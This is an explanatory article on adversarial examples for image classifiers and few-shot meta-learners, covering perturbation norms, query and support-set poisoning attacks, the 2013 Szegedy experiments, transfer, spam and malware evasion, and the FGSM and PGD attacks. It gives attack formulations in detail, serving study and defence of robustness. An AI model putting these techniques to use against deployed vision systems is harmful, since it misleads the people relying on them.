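# Adversarial examples in image classifiers and in models that adapt from a few examples

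## Image classifiers, small perturbations and learning from few examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a set of classes, such as cat, truck or plane. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the program get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that changes too small to see could make accurate classifiers give wrong answers. The problem also occurs outside laboratories. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed-limit signs among the well-known cases.

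The classifiers of 2013 learned from large collections of images and then stayed fixed. A few-shot learner instead builds a classifier for new classes from a few labelled examples that its user supplies. It is harder to determine whether few-shot learners share the weakness of fixed classifiers, because an attacker can tamper with these examples as well as with the image to be classified.

### Pixels, scores and gradients

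A digital image is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 255, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), so 3,072 in all. These numbers, in a fixed order, form a vector $x$. A classifier is a function that takes this vector and returns a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. The scores also depend on the function's adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights.

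Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a lecture from a Stanford course, work through an example small enough to check by hand. The image has four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and there are three classes: cat, dog and ship. Each class has four weights, one per pixel, and a constant. The dog score is

$$1.5 \times 56 + 1.3 \times 231 + 2.1 \times 24 + 0 \times 2 + 3.2 = 437.9.$$

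The same sum with the other weights gives −96.8 for cat and 60.75 for ship (the slide shows 61.95, which omits the constant), so the classifier outputs "dog". A neural network stacks many such weighted sums, with simple nonlinear steps between them. It may have millions of parameters, but it is still a function from pixel values to scores.

Choosing good parameters requires a measure of how wrong the scores are, called the loss. The usual loss converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, then takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. For example, if the correct class has a score of 3.2 and two others have 5.1 and −1.7, the correct class gets a probability of about 0.13 and the loss is about 2.04. If its probability were 0.99, the loss would be about 0.01.

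The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases slightly and everything else stays fixed. Training computes this gradient, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images.

Nothing in the calculus singles out the parameters, though. The loss depends on the pixels too, and so it has a gradient with respect to the pixels, with one entry for every number in the image. In the four-pixel example, raising the third pixel by one level raises the dog score by 2.1. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes from MIT, set the two problems side by side. Writing $\theta$ for the parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $\delta$ for the change to the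 image, training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x, y),$$

while an attack holds $\theta$ fixed and solves

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

The set $\Delta$ contains the changes the attacker may make. Without such a limit, the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a picture of a pig with a picture of an airliner.

### What counts as a small change

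Researchers usually set the limit with a norm, a single number for the size of a perturbation. Two are common:

- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots}$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change: $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$.

The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest norm a perturbation may have. Under the L-infinity norm, an attacker may change every pixel value at once, each by up to $\varepsilon$. A common budget is 8/255. Software often rescales pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so one original level becomes 1/255. A budget of 8/255 is therefore eight levels, or about 3% of the range, which means a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

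The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels has 21,168 values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If every value changes by 8/255, the L-infinity norm of the change is only about 0.03, but the L2 norm is about 4.6. If only one value changes, from 0 to 1, both norms are 1, which is the largest possible L-infinity norm. A small L-infinity limit therefore allows a faint change across the whole image but rules out a large change to a single value.

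Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, used the budget of 8/255 in early tests of few-shot learners, and *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) used it too. This budget is a convention that varies with the kind of image. For small images of handwritten characters, Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, allowed 0.3, or about 76 levels. They also classed this as unnoticeable, which seems generous, although a character usually stays legible after a change that large.

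Norms are also generally a poor measure of how similar two pictures look. Li and colleagues show three altered copies of one photograph, one with parts covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted, all at the same pixel distance from the original. A person would hardly notice the shift. A tight budget is a fair guarantee that the picture still shows the same thing, but it excludes many harmless changes, and robustness within the budget is little evidence of robustness to them.

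### Scoring a classifier under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. If a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack with a budget of 8/255 makes it misclassify 55 of those 90, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 35%. The attack must be named because a different one might make the model misclassify 70. A measured robust accuracy is an upper limit because an attack can fail to find a harmful perturbation that exists within the budget.

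How well the search goes depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. NIST acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption, made to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to submit images and see the model's outputs.

An attacker who can't access a model's gradients can make adversarial examples on their own model and then use them on the one they want to fool. Researchers call the attacker's model the surrogate and the other model the target, and they say the examples transfer if they also fool the target. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found evidence of transfer between networks trained on different images. Transfer matters for judging risk because an attack that requires full access to the target threatens far fewer systems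 than one that transfers.

### A task with 25 labelled images

Few-shot learning exists because labelled images are sometimes scarce. Goldblum and colleagues give the examples of recognising a face or a new object from a few photos. Medical researchers have tried few-shot methods on skin lesions and glaucoma.

The standard test is the 5-way 5-shot task, where "way" is the number of classes and "shot" is the number of labelled examples per class. Xu and colleagues built their tasks from mini-ImageNet, a collection of 100 classes with 600 colour images each, all 84 by 84 pixels. Each task uses five classes, such as lion, vase, bus, ant and bookshop. The model adapts to a support set of five labelled images per class, 25 in total. It then classifies query images, which are new images from the same five classes, and random guessing would give 20% accuracy. Xu and colleagues used 15 query images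 per class, or 75 per task, and averaged the results over 100 tasks.

Twenty-five images are far too few to train a neural network from scratch. When Xu and colleagues tried this with random starting parameters, accuracy was between 23.4% and 27.5%, depending on the number of training steps, which is hardly better than guessing. Meta-learning makes the task feasible. The developer first trains the model on many small tasks of the same form, made from other classes, so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. A model meta-trained with MAML reached 63.3% to 66.5% in the same experiments, though the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage because Xu and colleagues kept only tasks on which it did well. Goldblum and colleagues measured higher clean accuracies, from 70% to 78%, for three other methods on 5-shot mini-ImageNet.

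There are really two objects here, then, and it helps to keep them apart. One is the meta-learner, which is the product of long training and stays the same from task to task. The other is the adapted classifier, which the meta-learner produces from one support set and which serves for that task alone. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, write the meta-learner as a function $g$ that takes the support images $\boldsymbol{x}$ and their labels $\boldsymbol{y}$ and returns parameters for the task. The prediction for a query image $x^*$ is then

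$$f(x^*,\ g(\boldsymbol{x}, \boldsymbol{y})).$$

A fixed classifier's parameters are set before it receives the image, so an attacker can alter only the image. But here the prediction depends on 26 images, 25 of which are inputs to $g$.

### Two ways in

A query attack alters a query image after the model has adapted. The support set is clean and the adapted classifier is as good as it would ever have been. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $y^*$ for the correct label of the query image, the attacker looks for

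$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x^* + \delta,\ g(\boldsymbol{x}, \boldsymbol{y})),\ y^*\big), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Once the model has adapted, this is the same problem as attacking a fixed classifier. In both cases, altering one image produces one wrong answer.

A support attack alters support images so that adaptation yields a bad classifier. The perturbation moves inside $g$:

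$$\max_{\boldsymbol{\delta}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x^*,\ g(\boldsymbol{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta}, \boldsymbol{y})),\ y^*\big), \qquad \|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The attack leaves the labels and the query images unchanged. Someone who checked the support set would find 25 normal-looking pictures, each correctly labeled. But if the attack works, the classifier misclassifies unaltered pictures for as long as it remains in use.

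Computer-security researchers have older names for the two routes. Evasion means altering an input to a finished model, and poisoning means altering the data a model learns from. NIST places evasion at the deployment stage and poisoning at the training stage, a division that suits fixed classifiers better than support attacks. A support attack is poisoning, since the model learns from the altered images, but as Oldewage and colleagues stress, it happens after meta-training has finished. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's training data, only a way to get altered images into the few a user supplies.

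The support attacker faces difficulties that the query attacker does not. The attack must make the classifier fail on query images that the attacker may never have seen, so a perturbation that works for one known picture is not enough. Oldewage and colleagues optimise the attack on one set of query images and test it on others, whereas Xu and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to query images and use the loss on the clean support images instead. Altering every image in such a small support set would also be conspicuous and often impossible, so Xu and colleagues let the attacker alter only 1, 2, 5 or 10 of the 25 images, in addition to limiting the change to each pixel.

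Few-shot learners therefore raise two questions: whether the rebuilt classifier fails on slightly altered query images, and whether adaptation itself fails when some of the support images are slightly altered.

In 2020 Xu and colleagues called the robustness of meta-learning "still an open question". They could already cite findings that adapted classifiers were vulnerable to altered query images, so the open question was mainly about poisoned support sets. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (2021) still found only limited literature on these. In 2022 Oldewage and colleagues described their own support attack as, to the best of their knowledge, the first on trained few-shot classifiers, although Xu and colleagues had published one two years earlier.

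One could have argued the second part either way in advance. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) attributes the vulnerability of few-shot learners partly to the scarcity of their data. This is plausible because each image in a 5-shot task is a fifth of the learner's data for its class, while in a large dataset it might be a thousandth. On the other hand, a few-shot learner gets most of its ability from meta-training, which the attacker has not touched. If four of the five lion images in the support set are clean, a faint pattern on the fifth might have little effect.

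## The first experiments on imperceptible perturbations

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, found the first adversarial images in 2011. In the Scale AI interview *Christian Szegedy*, he recalled setting them aside for almost two years. He had planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks" but never wrote it. Then Wojciech Zaremba suggested a joint paper on various odd properties of neural networks. Several would-be contributors dropped out, and the paper ended up mostly about Szegedy's images. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) recalls coining the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper.

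*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, reports that the work began as an attempt to see which features of an image a network had learned to rely on, not as a study of security. The group looked for the smallest change that would give an image a different label. They expected the background to change or the object to take on a new shape, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

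This contradicted the common but unstated assumption that a network that classifies a photograph correctly should also classify every nearly identical image correctly, because a tiny change does not turn one object into another.

### Searching for the smallest change

Let $f(x)$ be the class that the network assigns to image $x$, with $m$ pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker picks a wrong label $l$ and looks for the smallest change $r$ that produces it:

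$$\min_{r}\ \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l \quad \text{and} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The last condition keeps every pixel value in the valid range, so the result is still an image. The attack fixes the outcome and makes the change as small as it can, with no preset perturbation budget.

The problem is hard to solve directly because $f$ jumps from one label to another and gives no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

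$$\min_{r}\ c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\ l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The loss is low when the network gives label $l$ a high probability. The constant $c$ sets how heavily the search penalizes changes to the image. If $c$ is small, the search changes the image more than it needs to, and if $c$ is large, the penalty keeps the change too small to alter the network's label.

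Suppose, for example, that $r$ is a single positive number, that the classifier switches from the original label to the target label when $r$ passes 1, and that the attack minimizes $cr + \ln(1+e^{1-r})$, where the second term is the loss. With $c = 0.1$ the minimum is at $r \approx 3.2$, over three times the necessary change. With $c = 0.4$ it is at about 1.4. With $c = 0.6$ it is at about 0.6, so the attack fails. The best choice of $c$ is just below 0.5, where $r$ is barely more than 1.

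A line search finds this value by repeating the minimisation with different values of $c$. Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the minimum $c$ that works, but this appears to be a slip, since a larger $c$ gives a smaller change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the aim more clearly, as finding the $c$ that yields an adversarial example at the minimum distance.

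Each minimisation used box-constrained L-BFGS. L-BFGS is a standard optimisation method that estimates a function's curvature from the last few gradients, which lets it take better steps than plain gradient descent. The box constraint keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1. The search needs the network's gradients, so this is a white-box attack.

The penalty method finds the exact answer when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the search may settle in a dip that is not the lowest. The distances in the paper are therefore upper limits, and smaller harmful changes may exist.

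### Ostriches

The best-known adversarial images target AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and searched for changes that would make the network label them "ostrich". The altered photographs look the same as the originals, and the researchers had to magnify the differences ten times to make them visible. They state that they chose the examples at random, with no selection afterwards.

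The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508. The paper defines distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x'_i - x_i)^2},$$

where $x'$ is the altered image and $n$ is the number of values. This is the L2 norm divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which makes images of different sizes comparable. On the scale from 0 to 255, a distortion of 0.0065 is about 1.7 levels. An attack that used the whole of the now common budget of 8/255 on every pixel value would have a distortion almost five times as large.

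A second experiment used a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from 10 million YouTube images without labels. The researchers trained a simple car detector on the network's output. After they slightly altered pictures of cars that the detector had recognised, it no longer classified them as cars. The weakness was therefore not limited to AlexNet or to networks trained with labels from start to finish. The researchers report that for every network they studied and every image they tried, their search found an adversarial example close to the original.

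### Handwritten digits and random noise

Most of the measurements come from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. The networks trained on it were small and quick to train, which made it practical to compare several designs. Two of them had two hidden layers, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200, and misclassified only about 1.6% of new digits. An average distortion of 0.058 was enough to reduce the smaller network's accuracy on its training digits to 0%, and 0.065 was enough for the larger.

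Linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, were just as fragile. An average distortion of 0.062 was enough to make one of them misclassify images. So depth can't be the whole cause, though early discussion often treated the problem as a flaw of deep networks.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, made a linear classifier harder to fool. Under an extreme penalty, the distortion needed to fool it rose to 0.14, but it also misclassified 20% of ordinary test digits, against 7.4% with a very light penalty. The added resistance was not worth that many errors, and the result was an early sign that making a classifier resistant to attack may reduce its accuracy on unaltered images.

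Szegedy and colleagues tested whether networks are simply sensitive to any disturbance by adding Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by an independent random amount. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as large as the adversarial distortion of about 0.06. Since pixel values only run from 0 to 1, this noise made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. The adversarial distortion left the digits easy to read, yet accuracy on them was 0%.

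Weaker noise had almost no effect. At a standard deviation of 0.1, more than the attacks on the two hidden-layer networks needed, neither network misclassified any training digits. Whether a change causes an error depends on its direction in the space of all images. A random direction is nearly always harmless, so the attacks use an optimiser to find one that causes errors.

### Images made for one network and shown to another

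If a perturbation works only because of chance features of one training run, it should not affect a different network. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by making adversarial digits for each of six MNIST models and running the other five models on them.

Digits altered to fool one model fooled the others at very different rates. Those made for the network with 200 units per layer caused an error rate of 20.3% in the network with 100, but those made for the smaller network caused only 6.6% in the larger. Digits made for the linear classifier with extreme weight decay fooled both networks almost half the time, though they also had the largest distortion, 0.14. The most resistant model was based on an autoencoder, and its first layer had learned to reconstruct digits before the model was trained on labels. Digits made for the 100-unit and 200-unit networks caused an error rate of at most 2.7%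 in it.

Some of the higher error rates in this experiment are not evidence of transfer. The linear classifier with extreme weight decay misclassified between 21% and 35% of the digits altered to fool other models, but it also misclassified 21.2% of its unaltered training digits. For most of these attacks, the increase was only a few percentage points.

All six models had learned from the same digits, which might explain why they shared errors. The authors therefore split the 60,000 training images in half and trained three new networks. Two, with different layer sizes, learned from the first half. The third learned from the second half and had the same layer sizes as one of the others. All three misclassified about 2% of ordinary test digits.

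The authors then made adversarial versions of the test digits, which none of the networks had seen in training. They tried these at the smallest distortion that worked, and again after stretching each perturbation to a distortion of 0.1 without changing its direction. For digits made against the first network, the error rates were:

| Network shown the digits | Smallest attack, 0.062 | Enlarged attack, 0.1 | Random noise, 0.1 |
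|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked network itself | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Other layer sizes, same half of the data | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same layer sizes, other half of the data | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The 5.9% error rate is not far above the network's 2.1% on clean digits. The 43% error rate is more impressive, because noise of the same size causes only 2.7% errors. Two networks that share no training images are vulnerable in related directions, even though they fail at different points.

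How the attack works helps explain the jump. The attack searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong label, so it stops just past the boundary where the first network's answer changes. Another network's boundary lies in a slightly different place, and the altered digit may not reach it. A larger change in the same direction often crosses both boundaries. Biggio and Roli likewise note that attacks aiming for high confidence in the wrong answer transfer better than minimal ones.

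Different training data weakened transfer more than different layer sizes did in this example, but three small networks are too few to establish a rule. Enlarged perturbations made for the network trained on the second half caused error rates of 27% in the network with the same layer sizes and 50% in the one with different sizes. The experiment does show that an attacker can cause errors without the target's parameters or training data.

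### How much each layer can stretch a change

Szegedy and colleagues also looked for the source of the instability in the weights. A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer can enlarge or shrink a difference between two inputs. Let $\phi_k$ be the function that layer $k$ computes. A Lipschitz constant for the layer is a number $L_k$ such that, for every input $x$ and change $r$,

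$$\|\phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x+r)\| \le L_k \|r\|.$$

A layer with $L_k = 3$ increases the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of three. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the factors $L_k$ multiply, and the whole network has the bound $L = L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K$.

The typical layer in AlexNet multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, adds constants $b$ and replaces negative results with zero, which gives $\max(0, Wx+b)$. Adding constants doesn't affect the difference between two inputs, and replacing negatives with zero can't enlarge it, so only the matrix can. The largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector is its largest singular value, which one can compute from the weights alone. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. For these layers the authors used a Fourier transform, which splits the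 layer's large matrix into a small one for each spatial frequency, and took the largest stretch over all frequencies.

Their bounds for the eight layers of AlexNet were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the rest. Multiplied together, they give

$$2.75 \times 10 \times 7 \times 7.5 \times 11 \times 3.12 \times 4 \times 4 \approx 790{,}000.$$

This leaves out the network's normalisation layers, for which the paper gives a separate formula. Pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small area, never enlarge a difference.

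The figure of 790,000 is an upper limit on how many times larger a small change to the image can grow, and the actual growth may be much smaller. The limit can be reached only if the direction that each layer stretches most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose that one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product of the bounds is 100, but the two layers together leave the size of every change the same.

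A small bound, on the other hand, would rule attacks out. If the correct class leads every other class by a margin $M$ in its final score, a change of size $\|r\|_2$ can reduce that lead by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|r\|_2$. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

$$\|r\|_2 < \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With a margin of 10 and $L = 790{,}000$, this guarantees the answer only for changes with an L2 norm below about 0.000009. Altering a single pixel value by one brightness level is a change of 0.004, so the guarantee, though true, is useless. If training could reduce $L$ to 10 with the same margin, the guarantee would cover every change with a norm below 0.7. The authors therefore suggested penalizing each layer's bound during training, but they did not test this.

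*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), slides from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, called the analysis "not very persuasive" because a Lipschitz constant is a global property. It measures the most that the network can stretch the distance between any two inputs, including inputs that look nothing like photographs, whereas an adversarial example depends on how the network behaves near one particular image. Szegedy and colleagues themselves acknowledged that the bounds do not explain why adversarial examples transfer.

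### The conjecture of rare but dense pockets

Szegedy and colleagues offered a conjecture to explain why networks do so well on ordinary test images when errors lie so close to them. Adversarial examples might form "pockets" that are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so dense that there is one near virtually every test image. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. There is a fraction as close as you like to any point on the number line, but a point picked at random has zero probability of being a fraction.

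The noise experiments fit this picture, since random changes rarely hit an error and a directed search always does. But the comparison with fractions is not literally true. The Lipschitz bound guarantees a region without errors, though possibly a tiny one, around every image that the network classifies correctly by a clear margin, so errors are not dense in the mathematical sense. An error with a clear margin is likewise surrounded by other errors, so unlike a fraction, it occupies some volume.

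The paper's own transfer experiment also counts against very small pockets. When the perturbations were enlarged from about 0.06 to 0.1, the attacked network still misclassified every digit, so the errors continued well beyond the point where the search had stopped. If the pockets were accidents of one network's training, it would also be hard to explain why a network trained on other digits had so many of them in the same places.

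*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) rejected the comparison of adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which Szegedy and his co-authors had made in 2013. Moving away from an image in one harmful direction produced wrong answers over long unbroken stretches, which the 2014 paper attributed to the largely linear behaviour of networks. Szegedy and his 2013 co-authors had been cautious on this point, writing that they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur.

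### A first trial of training on adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues also trained an MNIST network on a mixture of ordinary digits and adversarial examples. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units, and they kept replacing some of the adversarial examples with new ones made against the current network. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

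Altering only the pixels brought no improvement. The researchers also had to perturb the outputs of the hidden layers and train the layers above on those. Perturbations in the higher layers seemed the most useful.

The retrained network classified ordinary digits more accurately, but the paper gives no error rate for it under a new attack, so the trial leaves open whether adversarial examples make a network harder to fool. The method also required a separate L-BFGS search for every new example. Goodfellow and colleagues later gave this heavy computation as one reason nobody had experimented with the method extensively. Adversarial training became a practical defence only with faster attacks.

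### Earlier attacks on spam and malware filters

Researchers had fooled classifiers on purpose, and had used gradients to do it, before Szegedy and colleagues did. Biggio and Roli trace deliberate attacks on classifiers back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam message past a linear filter. They object to dating the whole field from the discovery of adversarial images.

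The closest predecessor appeared earlier in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, studied classifiers that label a file as malicious or legitimate. Such a classifier computes a score $g(x)$, which is positive for files it considers malicious. Starting from a malicious file $x^0$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{x}\ g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max},$$

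where $d$ measures how much the file has changed. The algorithm takes small steps down the gradient of $g$ and returns to the edge of the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. It does not stop as soon as the label changes. A file that only just passes as legitimate would be caught again if the defender moved the threshold slightly, so the attacker aims for a confident error.

They first illustrated the method on MNIST by altering a "3" until a linear classifier labeled it a "7". The main test used 1,000 PDF files, half of them malicious, which the classifiers classified by how often certain keywords occurred. Removing content can break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. Adding 5 to 10 was enough to get nearly every malicious file past a linear classifier.

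The attack worked almost as well without access to the target. Biggio and colleagues trained a surrogate of the same type on only 100 files that the target had labelled, and files altered to fool the surrogate usually fooled the target too. Biggio and Roli call this the first experiment to show transfer, while Goodfellow credits the observation to Szegedy's group. The PDF experiment seems to have come first for surrogates of the same type. The MNIST experiments also showed transfer between different designs and between networks with no training images in common.

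Neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the other PDF classifiers, but only because the attack was weak. Far from the boundary between the classes, the network's score hardly changed, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that pulled the altered file towards known legitimate ones, the search continued and many more files evaded detection. A gradient attack may therefore fail only because the gradient is too small to guide the search.

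Goodfellow regards the two discoveries as concurrent, and his earliest written record of Szegedy's work is an e-mail from 2012. The earlier attacks took advantage of the fact that a doctored PDF has to work but doesn't have to look like the original. The later paper, from Szegedy's group, showed that leading image classifiers of the time failed on altered photographs that people could not tell from the originals, and that an attacker could choose which wrong answer the classifier gave. ICLR (2024), the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, made it runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on attacks and defences.

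Later evaluations of robustness nevertheless draw more on Biggio and colleagues' formulation. The smallest harmful change measures how sensitive a classifier is, but Biggio and Roli argue that a real attacker would use all the freedom available to make the error as confident as possible. They recommend fixing a limit on the change, attacking as hard as that limit allows, and repeating the test with larger limits to see how fast accuracy falls.

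## How attacks use the gradient

The L-BFGS search of 2013 computed many gradients for each image. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that one gradient is often enough to find an adversarial example. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) follows from simple arithmetic on a linear model.

### Small changes that add up

Take a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by

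$$w \cdot \delta = w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2 + \dots + w_n\delta_n.$$

Because an L-infinity budget limits each $\delta_i$ separately, the attacker can maximise each term on its own, by adding $\varepsilon$ where the weight is positive and subtracting $\varepsilon$ where it is negative. The best perturbation is $\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, and it raises the score by

$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|).$$

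With 3,072 pixel values, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, a perturbation aligned with the signs of the weights moves the score by $3072 \times 0.01 \times 8/255 \approx 0.96$. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical movement for weights of equal size is $\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times 8/255 \approx 0.017$. Both perturbations change every value by eight levels, but the aligned one moves the score about 55 times as far. In an image with four times as many values and the same average weight, the effect of the aligned perturbation is four times as large, while that of the random one doubles.

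A shift of 0.96 changes the label only if the correct class's lead is small enough. The calculation shows how a linear model can classify an image correctly despite strong random noise, yet misclassify it when a much fainter pattern is added.

A neural network isn't linear, but over a short distance its loss is roughly

$$\text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx \text{loss}(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x \text{loss}(\theta, x, y),$$

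where $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The gradient now plays the part of the weights, so the best perturbation under this approximation is

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \text{loss}(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only its signs and moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this to work on deep networks because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier.

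In their best-known example, the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after the attack. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 0.007 on the network's internal scale, equivalent to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

On MNIST they allowed a change of 0.25, or about 64 levels, arguing that each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink and that people can still read the digits. A linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The allowed change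 there was 0.1, which is not comparable with 8/255 because the researchers had rescaled the images.

### Broad regions instead of pockets

Goodfellow and colleagues moved a handwritten 4 along the FGSM direction and plotted the network's ten scores, which followed nearly straight segments. The network misclassified the image over long unbroken stretches of this path, which they used as evidence against the conjecture that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. On the linear view, any sufficiently large step that has a positive dot product with the gradient is enough to cause an error, so errors fill broad regions.

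This may also explain transfer. Networks trained on the same task may learn similar weights, and a direction that harms one would then harm another. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea by running a linear classifier on digits that had fooled a maxout network. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which gives high scores only near certain learned points, the figure was 54.3%. That network's average confidence when fooled was also much lower, at 1.2%. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour was a major cause of transfer, though not the only one.

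Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of image space, and their gradient changes at the borders between regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds that the path from an original image to its FGSM version crosses many such regions, typically more than a path in a random direction, and concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation of adversarial examples.

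This does rule out exact linearity, but a score can change slope many times along a path and still be nearly linear. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed the target class's score along paths from ordinary images to adversarial ones and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. FGSM needs only this approximate linearity. Attacks that recompute the gradient along the way do better than FGSM, so the remaining curvature also matters.

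### Projected gradient descent

FGSM uses the slope at the original image for the whole distance. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single large step with several small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random start and made the result, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test. The attack has three parts:

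1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding to each pixel value a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the budget, by returning any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original to the nearest permitted value. Values must also stay within the brightness range.

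The attack then repeats the second and third parts a fixed number of times. In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss}(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Suppose a pixel value is 120, each step changes it by two levels, and the budget of eight allows values from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125, one step up takes it to 127 and another to 129, which the projection cuts to 128. The other pixels have also changed by then, so the slope for this one may have reversed. If it has, the next step takes the pixel to 126. FGSM would have set it to 128 or 112 in a single step and stopped.

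The loss has many separate peaks within the budget. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images, the end points lay far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks.

They also measured how much the choice of attack matters. The table gives the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained to resist PGD, under a budget of eight levels:

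| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
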